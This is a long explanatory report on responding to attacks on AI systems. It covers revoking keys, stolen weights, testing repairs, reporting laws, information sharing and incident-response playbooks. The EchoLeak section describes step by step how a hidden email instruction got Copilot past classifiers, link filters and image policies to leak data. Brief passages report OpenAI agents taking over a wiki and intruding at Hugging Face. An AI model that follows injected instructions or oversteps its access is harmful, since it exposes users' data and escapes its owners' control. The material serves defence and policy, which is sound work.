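A team should revoke any password or key that the attacker could have reached, including those that appeared in the agent's context or that its tools could read. It should issue replacements only after closing the attacker's way in, or the attacker may collect them too. It should also look for access that the agent created, such as an extra account, a scheduled task or a key for another agent, because changing the main password does not remove these.

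In the retailer's case, the attacker never needed a password, but the team should still replace the payment key if the agent could read it, because a hidden instruction might have made the agent reveal it.

Revoking a key works because the service checks the key each time someone uses it. Stolen model weights can't be revoked this way, because whoever has the file can run it on their own computers, copy it and pass it on without contacting the owner. Even if the owner changes every password and retrains its own model, the stolen copy still works, as do a model that someone built through extraction and the saved answers used to train it.

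The owner can close the leak, find out which version the thief took, and ask courts or hosting companies to remove public copies. The owner should also assume that the thief can now develop attacks in private, without query limits or a log of failed attempts. If the owner still runs the stolen version, it may need to replace that version or strengthen the controls around it. The stolen copy will keep working, though it will lose value as better models appear.

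### EchoLeak and the limits of a single fix

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) shows what a company can and can't repair after someone finds a prompt injection. Researchers at Aim Security demonstrated the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack.

1. The attacker emails an employee. The hidden instructions read like a request to a person, so Microsoft's classifier for prompt injections lets them through.
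2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot retrieves the email along with internal files, and follows the instructions to put sensitive details into a web address in its answer. The email also tells Copilot not to mention it.
3. Copilot normally removes links to outside sites, but its filter misses a less common way of writing them.
4. The attacker has Copilot present the link as an image, which the employee's software tries to load without a click.
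5. A security policy blocks images from unapproved sites, so the attacker routes the request through a Microsoft Teams service on the approved list. That service contacts the attacker's server and delivers the data.

Aim reported the problem in January 2025, Microsoft finished a fix on its own servers in May, and both disclosed the problem publicly on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10 and called the weakness "AI command injection", according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The US National Vulnerability Database scored it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*.

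The CVE record that GCVE publishes lists the product as exclusively a hosted service, so customers had nothing to install and the fix reached all of them. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*, an advisory on a later weakness in the same product, also requires no customer action. This is an advantage over ordinary software, whose owners may leave a patch uninstalled for months. But customers depended on Microsoft to choose the repair and to judge whether it worked.

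*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier, similar weakness in Copilot, found in February 2024 and fixed by Microsoft that July. An email could make Copilot search the user's inbox and hide the results in a link, but unlike EchoLeak, the attack required the user to click it. ShadowLeak, the attack on ChatGPT, was reported in the same month that EchoLeak became public. All three fixes blocked specific attack routes, but the models still cannot reliably distinguish an outsider's text from their owner's instructions.

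A company can reduce the harm from attacks that nobody has found yet by limiting what an injected instruction can do. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside content apart from internal files, restricting access according to where content came from, and giving the assistant as few permissions as possible. Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside emails out of Copilot's context in some situations. This makes Copilot less useful, because it then can't use a customer's email to answer a question about that customer. According to *Trust No AI*, Amazon stopped displaying links in its assistant, Amazon Q for Business. That works against any injection that relies on a link, however the attacker words it.

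The retailer is in a similar position. It can stop copying unreviewed forum posts into the index, which closes the route this attacker used. But its agent still has to read customers' tickets, and the next attacker can put instructions in them.

### Testing a repair when outputs vary

The retailer can check whether the poisoned article is gone by searching the index, the saved answers and the agent's notes, which gives a definite answer for the copies it knows how to recognise. It can also test whether the repaired agent would resist a similar article, but it can only estimate the probability, because the agent may refuse one request and grant the next.

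To test the repair, the team sets up a copy of the system with an imitation payment service and plants a new hostile article in its index. The team should test the old agent first. If the attack works in 90 of 300 trials before the repair and in none of 300 afterwards, the repair has clearly helped. If the attack hardly ever worked on the old agent, a clean result after the repair would prove little.

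Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible with 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Dividing three by the number of trials approximates *p*, giving about 1% for 300 trials. With one failure in 300, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

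Even a 1% success rate is a risk because an attacker needs only one success. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

| Attacker's tries | Chance of at least one success if *p* is 1% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 500 | 99.3% |

The failure rate would have to be about 0.002%, or one in 50,000, to limit an attacker with 500 tries to a 1% chance of success. The team would need roughly 149,000 trials without a failure to establish a rate that low with 95% confidence.

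The trials must also be independent and resemble the attacks the team is worried about. Running one message 300 times measures only the agent's response to that message. The team should vary the wording and position of the hidden instruction, and clear the agent's memory between trials. A determined attacker will still look for wordings the team did not think of, so the real failure rate may be higher than the measured one.

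Repeating the whole test until the agent passes can also give a false result. An agent that fails 0.5% of the time has about a 22% chance of passing 300 trials. If the team runs the test five times and keeps the best result, that chance rises to about 71%. The team should fix the number of trials in advance and count every failure.

The retailer can't make the agent safe enough by testing alone, so it should add limits that don't depend on the model. The payment service could reject any damage claim without a photograph, and engineers can test that rule like any other software. The retailer could also require a person to approve refunds above a certain amount. Blocking an account after ten suspicious requests would limit the attacker to the second row of the table, at least until they opened another account.

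### Restarting in stages

CoSAI recommends a gradual return to service with closer monitoring than usual. The retailer might begin by having the agent draft replies for staff to check and send. It could then let the agent answer 5% of tickets, or 1,000 a day, while people still approve every refund. If a missed copy of the article reached 0.3% of tickets, it would appear in about three of those conversations a day. Staff could easily overlook these, so the team should have software search the retrieval log for passages that resemble the article.

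Before each stage, the team decides what would make it go back to an earlier one. A single refund that broke the photograph rule might be enough. The team should restore the refund permission last, with a daily limit on the total refunded, and the person on duty should be able to revoke it without waiting for a manager.

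## Reporting incidents and sharing information

An attack that one company has contained may still be under way at others. In Thapa and colleagues' hypothetical case, an electricity operator's AI assistant recommended an unsafe switching action because an attacker had tampered with a supplier's documents. If an engineer rejected the advice and the team found the false document the same afternoon, the power would stay on and nobody would be hurt. But the supplier sends the same documents to other operators, whose engineers may be busier or more trusting.

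The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a talk at NIST's May workshop by an industry body for developers of the most capable models, distinguishes three activities:

- **Incident reporting** is a formal notice to a government body that a qualifying incident has happened. It goes in one direction, within a set period, and helps the authority oversee the industry.
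- **Information sharing** is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Its purpose is to learn and to prevent attacks, so it need not wait for an incident.
- **Incident response** is the joint work of containing and repairing the damage, in real time, by internal teams and the other parties affected.

The supplier, other operators and the regulator each need different information from the operator. The supplier needs the false document at once, so that it can find where the document came from. Other operators need something to search for in their own systems, such as the document's title or hash. The regulator needs to know what could have happened to the power supply. The Forum warns against treating a duty to report as a substitute for the ability to respond, since an authority might receive the operator's report on time but have nobody who can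 examine a poisoned index.

### The legal duties in December 2026

Some of the rules that matter most in Europe and the United States deal with AI, and others with cybersecurity in general.

| Rule, and whom it binds | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73: providers of high-risk AI systems | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office in some cases |
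| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its code of practice: providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same harms; the code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a breach | AI Office |
| California's SB 53: developers of frontier models | Death or injury from stolen or altered weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police |
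| New York's RAISE Act: developers of frontier models | Includes catastrophic harm, and death or injury from loss of control or stolen weights | 72 hours | State office known as DIGIT |
| EU's NIS2 directive: mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, such as energy and health | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, and a final report a month later | National CSIRT or regulator |
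| US CIRCIA rule (not yet final): covered operators of critical infrastructure | A qualifying cyber incident; a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours after a ransom payment | CISA |

Several of these duties are not yet in force. Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but it binds only providers of high-risk systems. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the July amendments to the Act, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements for such systems until at least December 2027. Until then, the reporting duty probably covers few systems. Once the requirements apply, a company that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model will report to the AI Office, while one that builds on another company's model will normally report to a national authority.

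Companies can sign the voluntary code of practice to show how they meet Article 55, which is binding. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for serious incident reports.

The American state laws reach very few companies. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and an Illinois law takes effect in 2027.

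The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) would apply to far more organisations, but CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 to finish the rule that puts the act into effect. The White House received the final version for review on 1 October 2026 and had not approved it by 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA, although some industries have their own reporting rules. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, from the law firm Wiley, notes that the final text is not public, so nobody outside government knows how far CISA has addressed companies' complaints about scope, short deadlines and duplicate reports.

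Responders often won't know the cause of an incident when a deadline arrives. The Frontier Model Forum lists deadlines too short for thorough analysis among the common mistakes in designing reporting rules. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) explains that Article 73 accepts an incomplete first report. Until a provider has told the authorities, the article also forbids it to alter the system during an investigation in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the cause. A team that may have to delete a poisoned memory quickly should therefore copy it first and have a brief first report ready to send.

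### When nobody is hurt

None of the AI-specific laws clearly requires anyone to report the electricity operator's case.

Suppose that the assistant counts as high-risk because it helps to run the electricity supply, and that the postponed requirements have taken effect. The attacker compromised the integrity of the system's data, so this is an AI cybersecurity incident under the JCDC's working definition. But Article 73 requires a report only for a serious incident, defined as an incident or malfunction that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025), and this attack led to none. If the engineer had followed the assistant's advice and blacked out a city, the provider might have had to report the same attack within two days.

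Articles 20 and 26 of the Act may partly fill this gap. Providers and users who find that a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must inform the authorities, even if the system has not yet hurt anyone. But a team that removed the false document within hours could argue that the risk had gone.

The code of practice and the state laws bind the developer of the underlying model, and nobody tampered with that model. Even when someone attacks the model itself, the state laws may not require a report. In both California and New York, the theft of a frontier model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The European code is stricter because its five-day deadline covers the theft of weights. But the Act's own definition does not mention security breaches, so a provider could dispute whether it must report a theft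 that has caused none of the listed harms.

NIS2 fits the operator's case best. It covers electricity companies, defines an incident by what happened to data and services, and includes incidents that could have caused severe disruption but did not. A European operator would probably have to send its first warning within 24 hours. An American operator would have to wait for the final CIRCIA text to learn whether a false document that nobody acted on is serious enough to report.

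The older rules therefore cover this attack better than the laws written for AI, but they still leave out many victims. A small recruitment firm with a poisoned hiring agent would probably have no duty to report the attack under NIS2, and Article 73 would not apply either if the firm noticed the poisoning before the agent rejected anyone.

Safety researchers call such a case a near miss, and Pustozerova and colleagues consider near misses a valuable source of lessons. According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, the code of practice mentions them three times. Companies that sign the code use near misses to identify risks, to decide when to reassess their safety framework and to update their model reports. The AI Act never mentions them. A model developer may therefore learn from a near miss without the AI Office hearing about it at the time.

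### Reports that companies have filed

OpenAI has filed at least one report that the law may not have required. In September 2026, the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over. Hennis, who writes for a company that sells compliance training, argues that the takeover does not obviously meet the legal definition of a serious incident, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. The code may have made filing easier, because its signatories recognise that a report is "not an admission of wrongdoing". OpenAI had also just promised to disclose more, which gave it a reason to appear open.

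The Commission did not say when the report arrived or which article OpenAI filed it under, so outsiders can't tell whether the report met the "without undue delay" standard. This matters because the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover.

OpenAI also told the AI Office about its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Act made that incident reportable but may not cover future ones. If Reuters is right that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face's public disclosure, a broader definition of reportable incidents or a shorter deadline could not have made OpenAI report it before then.

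*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The request for a count suggests that the Commission was not sure it had heard about all of them. Civil society groups and researchers have since urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check what providers report about themselves.

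### Voluntary channels

Where no law applies, the electricity operator can still choose to tell somebody.

CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025. According to CISA, about 150 specialists from government, industry and other countries helped shape it through two exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI. An operator reporting an attack would describe what happened, how it noticed, which AI system was affected, and any technical evidence that could help others recognise the attack. It could also limit how widely CISA shares the information. CISA would then analyse the report and compare it with others, and might warn likely targets or coordinate a response with its partners.

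CISA can protect what companies submit from public disclosure. In November 2026, it introduced a more detailed form for all cyber incidents. The form records whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider, and describes the attacker's activity in ATT&CK terms. Mascellino does not mention ATLAS, MITRE's equivalent for attacks on AI. A false document that misleads an AI assistant does not fit these categories well, so the operator would need to explain the attack in words, or CISA might file it with ordinary tampering.

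MITRE launched its **AI Incident Sharing** service in 2024. Anyone can submit an incident through its website, and MITRE removes identifying details before sharing the data with a community of contributors. This suits an operator that wants to warn others without becoming known as a victim. Organisations that submit incidents can apply to join the community. Pustozerova and colleagues note that MITRE's format covers AI systems in general, not agents in particular, and that there is still no standard for security reports about agents. Two companies might therefore describe the same attack on an agent's memory in ways that are hard to compare.

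**The Frontier Model Forum.** The Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, and they exchange three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks and data poisoning
- threats, such as methods that outsiders use to gain access to a model or manipulate it
- "capabilities of concern", such as a model's ability to help with biological weapons or advanced hacking

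The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting. This makes it easier for developers to be frank, because they can tell rivals about a jailbreak before anyone has decided whether it is a reportable incident. The Forum worries that badly designed rules could end this frankness if a conversation between companies started a legal deadline. Its members have an obvious interest in keeping reporting duties narrow, but the concern is reasonable, since company lawyers would respond to such rules by restricting what engineers may say.

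The electricity operator is not a member, so it would depend on the model's developer to relay warnings to and from members. Outsiders can use FLARE-AI to report to some developers, but it was designed more for flaws than for attacks already under way.

### A sharing center for AI, and the missing legal shield

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC, an information sharing and analysis center for AI security. The Department of Homeland Security was to set it up with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. According to Cybersecurity Dive, it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. An electricity company and a bank that use the same model could then learn about an attack on that model from the same center.

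The last confirmed news of the AI information-sharing center dates from February 2026, just over six months after the plan. Nick Andersen, CISA's head of cybersecurity, said that a draft memo on how to create it was circulating among agencies, that officials were still considering several options, and that there was no timetable. According to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*, he said the government did not want to copy existing private-sector groups. He also wanted to avoid a design so poor that companies later felt the need to build their own group. The Frontier Model Forum was already doing part of the center's intended work for its members.

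It has since become less clear which agency would lead. In August 2026, a report called for the government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector with CISA as its lead agency, according to *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026). But when the White House promoted a new AI task force that autumn, public discussions of it left out CISA. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without the agency. On 12 November, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (EconoTimes, 2026). AI-powered attacks are different from attacks on AI, though one reporting channel could serve both.

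Companies also disagree with the government about legal protection. For almost two decades, they discussed threats with officials through the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC). The Department of Homeland Security dismantled CIPAC and 15 months later set up a successor called the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). CIPAC had protected participants from liability, so executives could discuss incidents in a group without fearing antitrust or regulatory trouble. The new charter omits this protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Errol Weiss, the security chief of the health sector's ISAC, said the government must deal with the legal risks that keep companies from discussing sensitive incidents.

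Andersen has defended the need for a new structure by saying that CIPAC's charter never focused on cybersecurity, and that its replacement would allow working groups on particular topics and include operators that had no clear place before. These are good reasons to replace CIPAC, but they do not explain why the replacement should offer less protection.

The gap would matter especially for AI, because leading developers compete directly and regulators may object when rivals meet in private to agree on what to release or block. The federal law on sharing threat information partly addresses this problem, but it is due to expire on 11 December. Three dozen business groups urged Congress in November to renew it (Geller, 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*). If the law lapses while ANCHOR-CI still has no protection of its own, a company invited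 to join an AI-ISAC would have good reason to put legal caution ahead of sharing technical information.

### What aviation does differently

Turri argued at NIST's workshop that AI incident reporting should borrow from aviation, which requires accident reports and also accepts confidential reports. Turri proposed a mandatory repository under federal oversight to collect first-hand reports that investigators can check, and a separate, de-identified channel where engineers and whistleblowers could describe failures without fear of punishment.

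American aviation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents, and the board investigates. Pilots, mechanics and controllers can also report mistakes and near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976.

1. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway sends NASA an account, with a name and telephone number on a detachable strip.
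2. NASA's analysts may call to clarify what happened.
3. They return the strip to the pilot and remove details that could identify the people involved.
4. The account goes into a public database, and NASA alerts the responsible organisation if it describes a continuing danger.

The Federal Aviation Administration, which can suspend a pilot's licence, does not receive the name of a pilot who reports an incident. The agency will usually waive the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

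An equivalent for AI would suit the electricity operator, whose engineer could describe the false document to a body with no power to fine the company. Other operators would learn that a supplier's documents had contained unsafe switching advice, and what had made the engineer suspicious. If a dozen similar accounts arrived in a month, analysts could see that the attack was spreading, even if no case had caused harm.

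The case for also making some reports compulsory is strong. Companies that report by choice may leave out the incidents that embarrass them most, so voluntary reports can't establish how common an attack is. A duty to report also protects honest companies from looking less secure than rivals that stay silent. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as a main purpose of reporting, which works only if authorities receive enough reports to detect those patterns.

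The aviation comparison has weaknesses, though. Pilots have a good reason to report because it helps protect their licences, but AI engineers have no licence and may risk their jobs by reporting. An AI scheme would need some other incentive, such as protection from dismissal or a limit on the company's liability. Removing names from reports may also provide less anonymity in AI. Thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft, but only a few companies run the largest models, so a detailed account of an unusual system could immediately identify its owner.

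There is no consensus on how far such a scheme should go. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that existing proposals make different and sometimes conflicting design choices, and that nobody had comprehensively analysed when each choice is appropriate.

### Secrets, lawsuits and attackers who read reports

Companies usually worry first about trade secrets, because a useful report on a poisoned agent may reveal their prompts, tools, suppliers and security controls. New York therefore exempts RAISE Act reports from its public records law. This protects the developer, but it also prevents other companies and the public from learning from the incident unless the state shares the information. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through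 a platform that financial regulators already use. That would help regulators compare cases, but would not by itself warn the electricity operator.

Legal exposure is harder to remove. The European code's statement that a report is not an admission may reassure a company dealing with the AI Office, but it does not stop a customer from suing over the same facts. In New York, DIGIT oversees the reports, while the attorney general has created a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Separating the offices does not create the trust that NASA has, because a developer must still expect its report to lead to enforcement. Complete immunity would also be a mistake, because a company could escape liability for its negligence by reporting it. Aviation's compromise of protecting honest mistakes but not crimes seems a better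 starting point.

Incident reports can also help attackers. An attacker who learns why an engineer rejected a false document can write a more convincing one. This danger lasts longer for AI than for much ordinary software, because a vendor may block one wording of an attack without fixing the underlying weakness. Pustozerova and colleagues add that attackers may target the reporting system itself, which could hold details of many unrepaired weaknesses. Attackers could also flood the system with false reports. If the authority uses a language model to sort reports, the model could follow a malicious instruction quoted in an honest report.

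Reporters can reduce these risks by varying how much detail each recipient gets. The operator could send the full document to its supplier and to a trusted national team, through a channel that treats the text as hostile. Other operators might receive only the document's hash, the supplier's name and advice to check recent switching recommendations. The public account could come after the supplier has cleaned its collection, and explain what went wrong without reproducing the text.

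## What the written procedures cover and how ready organisations are

An electricity operator that finds a false document in its AI assistant's sources has little time to work out who may switch the assistant off, which records to copy and whom to warn. A team can settle these questions in advance in a playbook, a written sequence of steps and decisions for one type of incident. Several organisations have published guides to help companies write playbooks for AI incidents.

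### Four guides compared

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, wrote a guidebook in 2024. Brennen (2026) presented the guidebook's main recommendations at NIST's May workshop, in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses, published its *GenAI Incident Response Guide 1.0* (2025) in July 2025. CoSAI, the industry coalition, published its framework, which includes sample playbooks, that October. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed with its *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026).

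| Guide | Written for | Incidents covered | Most specific content | Examples it draws on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Security leaders, responders, engineers, compliance staff and project managers | Attacks on AI, but also bias, drift and phishing emails written with AI | Roles, log fields and six sample playbooks | Mostly attacks that researchers devised |
| OWASP | Security staff with no deep knowledge of generative AI | Attacks on generative AI and its failures | Signs of an incident for each layer of an AI system | Problems in real products |
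| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Executives, security teams, policymakers and small firms | Any AI behaviour that exceeds what an organisation or society will tolerate | Two criteria for judging how prepared a system is | Imagined future scenarios |
| Brennen, for In-Q-Tel | Organisations that already respond to ordinary security incidents | Failures and attacks that cause or could cause harm | Nine topics for a policy, and a containment plan for each system | 169 incidents reported in the media |

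There appears to be no public account of a team following any of the four through a real attack.

All four cover much more than attacks. CoSAI's list of AI security incidents includes a home assistant that closes a curtain when somebody says "thanks". One of OWASP's opening examples is an Air Canada chatbot that misled a customer, with no attacker involved. The breadth is useful because responders see a wrong answer before they know its cause. Japan's AI Safety Institute adds that teams often detect an AI incident through their usual security processes and learn only during analysis that AI was involved.

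Another reason for In-Q-Tel was its 2021 analysis, with BNH.AI, of 169 AI incidents that the media had reported since 1988. The analysis found that 95% involved no attacker, which leaves only about eight attacks. However, the figure is old and depends on what reached the news. The media may quickly report that a chatbot insulted a customer, but a company may never find out that someone has copied its model, or may prefer not to disclose it.

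A broad definition can still miss some attacks. In-Q-Tel defines an AI incident as an event caused by an AI system's undesirable or unexpected behaviour. Breaking into a server and copying a model's weights does not change how the model behaves, so the theft would not obviously count as an incident. A company that adopts this definition should make sure its ordinary security plan covers stolen weights.

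### Who does what in the CoSAI framework

CoSAI provides a sample chart showing how an incident commander, an AI engineer, legal staff and communications staff share each task. When a model has to be taken offline, for example, the engineer does the work, the commander is accountable for the decision, legal staff advise and communications staff are kept informed. For public statements, communications staff do the work and legal staff are accountable for it.

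CoSAI tells readers to adapt the chart, and the online retailer with the poisoned forum article would need to do so. The chart omits the manager whose staff would have to answer the tickets if the agent went offline, and the company that supplies the model. It also has lawyers advise before anyone takes a model offline, which could delay a weekend shutdown by hours. The retailer could agree in advance that the engineer on duty may remove the refund tool without the commander, who would be needed only for a full shutdown.

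The division of work between companies gets less attention. CoSAI makes providers responsible for the model's robustness, its built-in safeguards and the machines it runs on. Customers are responsible for their prompts and filters, and for detecting incidents. This is a reasonable starting point, but a customer who detects strange behaviour often can't tell whether the provider has changed the model. CoSAI therefore advises companies to specify in their contracts what each party must do during an incident.

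The framework also lists twelve fields that a log should contain, including the full prompt and answer, the model version, the documents retrieved and the tools called. None of these fields covers what an agent writes to its memory, although CoSAI (2025) included memory changes among the important records when it announced the framework. The manufacturer whose agent paid a false supplier could have logged all twelve fields and still had no direct record of when the false bank details entered the agent's memory.

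### One playbook from trigger to closure

CoSAI's six sample playbooks cover poisoned training data, prompt injection, poisoned retrieval, stolen cloud credentials and two attacks on agents' memory. They follow the style of CACAO, a standard for playbooks that software can read. A CACAO playbook is a chain of steps. Some hold commands for a computer or instructions for a person, and others determine which step comes next according to a condition. Companies can sign playbooks digitally, share them, and have security software carry out the automatic parts.

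The prompt injection playbook would work as follows for the retailer.

1. **Detect.** Software scans customers' messages, retrieved documents and the agent's configuration for known attack templates.
2. **Decide whether there is an attack.** If the scan finds nothing, the playbook ends.
3. **Identify the route.** The attack came through a user's message, a retrieved document or the agent's configuration.
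4. **Contain.** For a user's message, the system suspends the session and a person reviews it. For a retrieved document, the system applies stricter checks, ranks the document lower or removes content. If the configuration is at fault, the agent goes offline for a security review.
5. **Alert.** The security operations center, the team that watches for attacks, receives the details and a trace.
6. **Log.** Somebody or something records the incident in a register, and the playbook ends.

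The retailer's response might never have got past the second step. The attacker's instruction to skip a request for photographs may not resemble any known template. A clerk noticed the false refunds, but the playbook has no provision for reports from people.

Even if the scan had found the article, the retailer would still have had to choose between ranking it lower and removing it. The choice matters because a lower-ranked article can still reach the agent when a customer's question matches it closely. The playbook includes no step for saving a copy of the index before either change, although CoSAI elsewhere advises responders to copy evidence before they contain an attack. It also has no measure of severity, so a single failed attempt gets the same response as 720 affected conversations.

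The playbook's largest gap is in what to do after the attack is logged. The retailer would have a filtered index and a record of the attack, but no instructions for finding the affected conversations, checking the agent's notes, reversing refunds or replacing the payment key. Nobody tests whether a similar article would work. If the attack had come through a customer's message, the playbook would have called for suspending that customer's session "temporarily", but it has no step for restoring it.

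Much of the missing material is elsewhere in the framework. CoSAI's general instructions include trying to reproduce the attack after a repair, returning the system to service gradually and getting approval from senior staff. Its playbook template requires severity criteria, recovery steps and prepared messages for the people affected. The sample playbook does not follow that template, so a team would have to combine the two itself.

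Software may have trouble with this playbook too. It labels its branching steps "decision" and its type "incident-response", and neither label is among the step and playbook types that CoSAI lists for CACAO. The playbook also contains no commands. A program that follows the CACAO standard strictly would probably reject it, though a person can read it as a flow chart.

The playbook for poisoned training data comes closer to the standard. A program scans the data for unusual examples, with a default threshold of 0.85 for a suspicious score. An analyst then reviews the scores and judges how likely poisoning is. Distinguishing poisoned examples from merely unusual ones is the hardest part of the work. The playbook ends with the analyst's judgment, so it gives no next step if the analyst confirms an attack.

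One of the memory playbooks goes further by having the team isolate the agent's session, save and analyse the suspicious memory, delete or relabel it, and reset the agent if the attack affected its planning, but it does not include a test of the repaired agent. Its detector checks for drift in meaning, duplicated entries and chains of reasoning that lead towards a harmful action. A single line about a supplier's new bank account might show none of these signs, so the detector could miss it.

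The prompt injection and poisoning playbooks do not match the description in CoSAI's announcement, which calls the playbooks "immediately usable" and says that each includes triage criteria and recovery procedures. They are better treated as first drafts, which still give a team something to start from. CoSAI also promises real cases, including attacks on financial institutions, but the bank in the framework is Capital One, whose 2019 breach was a theft from cloud storage, not an attack on an AI system. The case is relevant to AI systems that run in the cloud, but it does not test the new parts of the framework.

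### What the other three guides add

CoSAI's prompt injection playbook starts after somebody has decided what kind of attack to look for. OWASP covers the earlier stage in a chapter on distinguishing AI incidents from ordinary security incidents, with criteria for each layer of the system and a short reference guide. This could help the first person to receive the clerk's report, who knows only that some refunds look wrong. OWASP's opening examples include a way to run code through a maths application called MathGPT, a data leak through ChatGPT's Operator agent, and EchoLeak. Such examples of faults in familiar products are probably a better introduction for a security analyst than a taxonomy.

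The Japanese book offers a way to think about preparation, and the institute expects to publish procedures later. The institute judges an AI system by observability (how well people can see what the system is doing and why) and controllability (how precisely they can limit the harm). The retailer has both, because it logs retrieved documents and can revoke the agent's payment key. Without the log, it could stop the agent but would not know which conversations to check, and might shut down more than it needed to. The institute calls this "limited observation". If the retailer had the log but could not revoke the key, it would see the false refunds but be unable to stop them.

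These criteria are useful for deciding what to buy or build before an attack. The institute is less careful in arguing for them. It assumes that AI updates itself during operation, but many deployed models do not. It also imagines AI that diagnoses an incident and decides how to limit the damage, which would give attackers another agent to deceive.

Brennen concentrates on the period before anyone understands the attack. She points out that it can take weeks to find out why an AI system went wrong, so every system should have a short-term containment plan before it goes into service that sets out what to do with it in the meantime. For the retailer, the plan could be a single page that explains how to remove the refund tool, who will handle refunds by hand, and how long they can keep doing so.

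In-Q-Tel's nine policy topics include who makes decisions, how to reproduce and verify an incident, and how to document who has handled the evidence. They also include when to keep watching an attacker instead of stopping them, which CoSAI's prompt injection playbook doesn't cover. A company that suspects model extraction might let the queries continue for a day to learn which accounts work together. The retailer would have much less reason to wait, because each hour could cost it more refunds.

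### What NIST has published since May 2026

NIST's general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, has a far larger readership than any of these documents, so an update for AI could matter more than all of them. When Raunak and Cihon presented the plan for an update in May 2026, they left open whether the existing guidance was sufficient and whether attacks on AI systems led to a different kind of incident. Nelson pointed out that the guide is for every organisation's response team, whether or not the organisation uses AI, so detailed advice on poisoned models would be irrelevant to some readers.

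On 2 November, NIST published a report on the workshop. By then it had begun to use "super intelligence", or SI, in place of "AI", including in the workshop's name. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin announcing the report, more than 400 people took part. The update to SP 800-61 is still listed as future work, along with improving evidence collection, helping model developers prepare, and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

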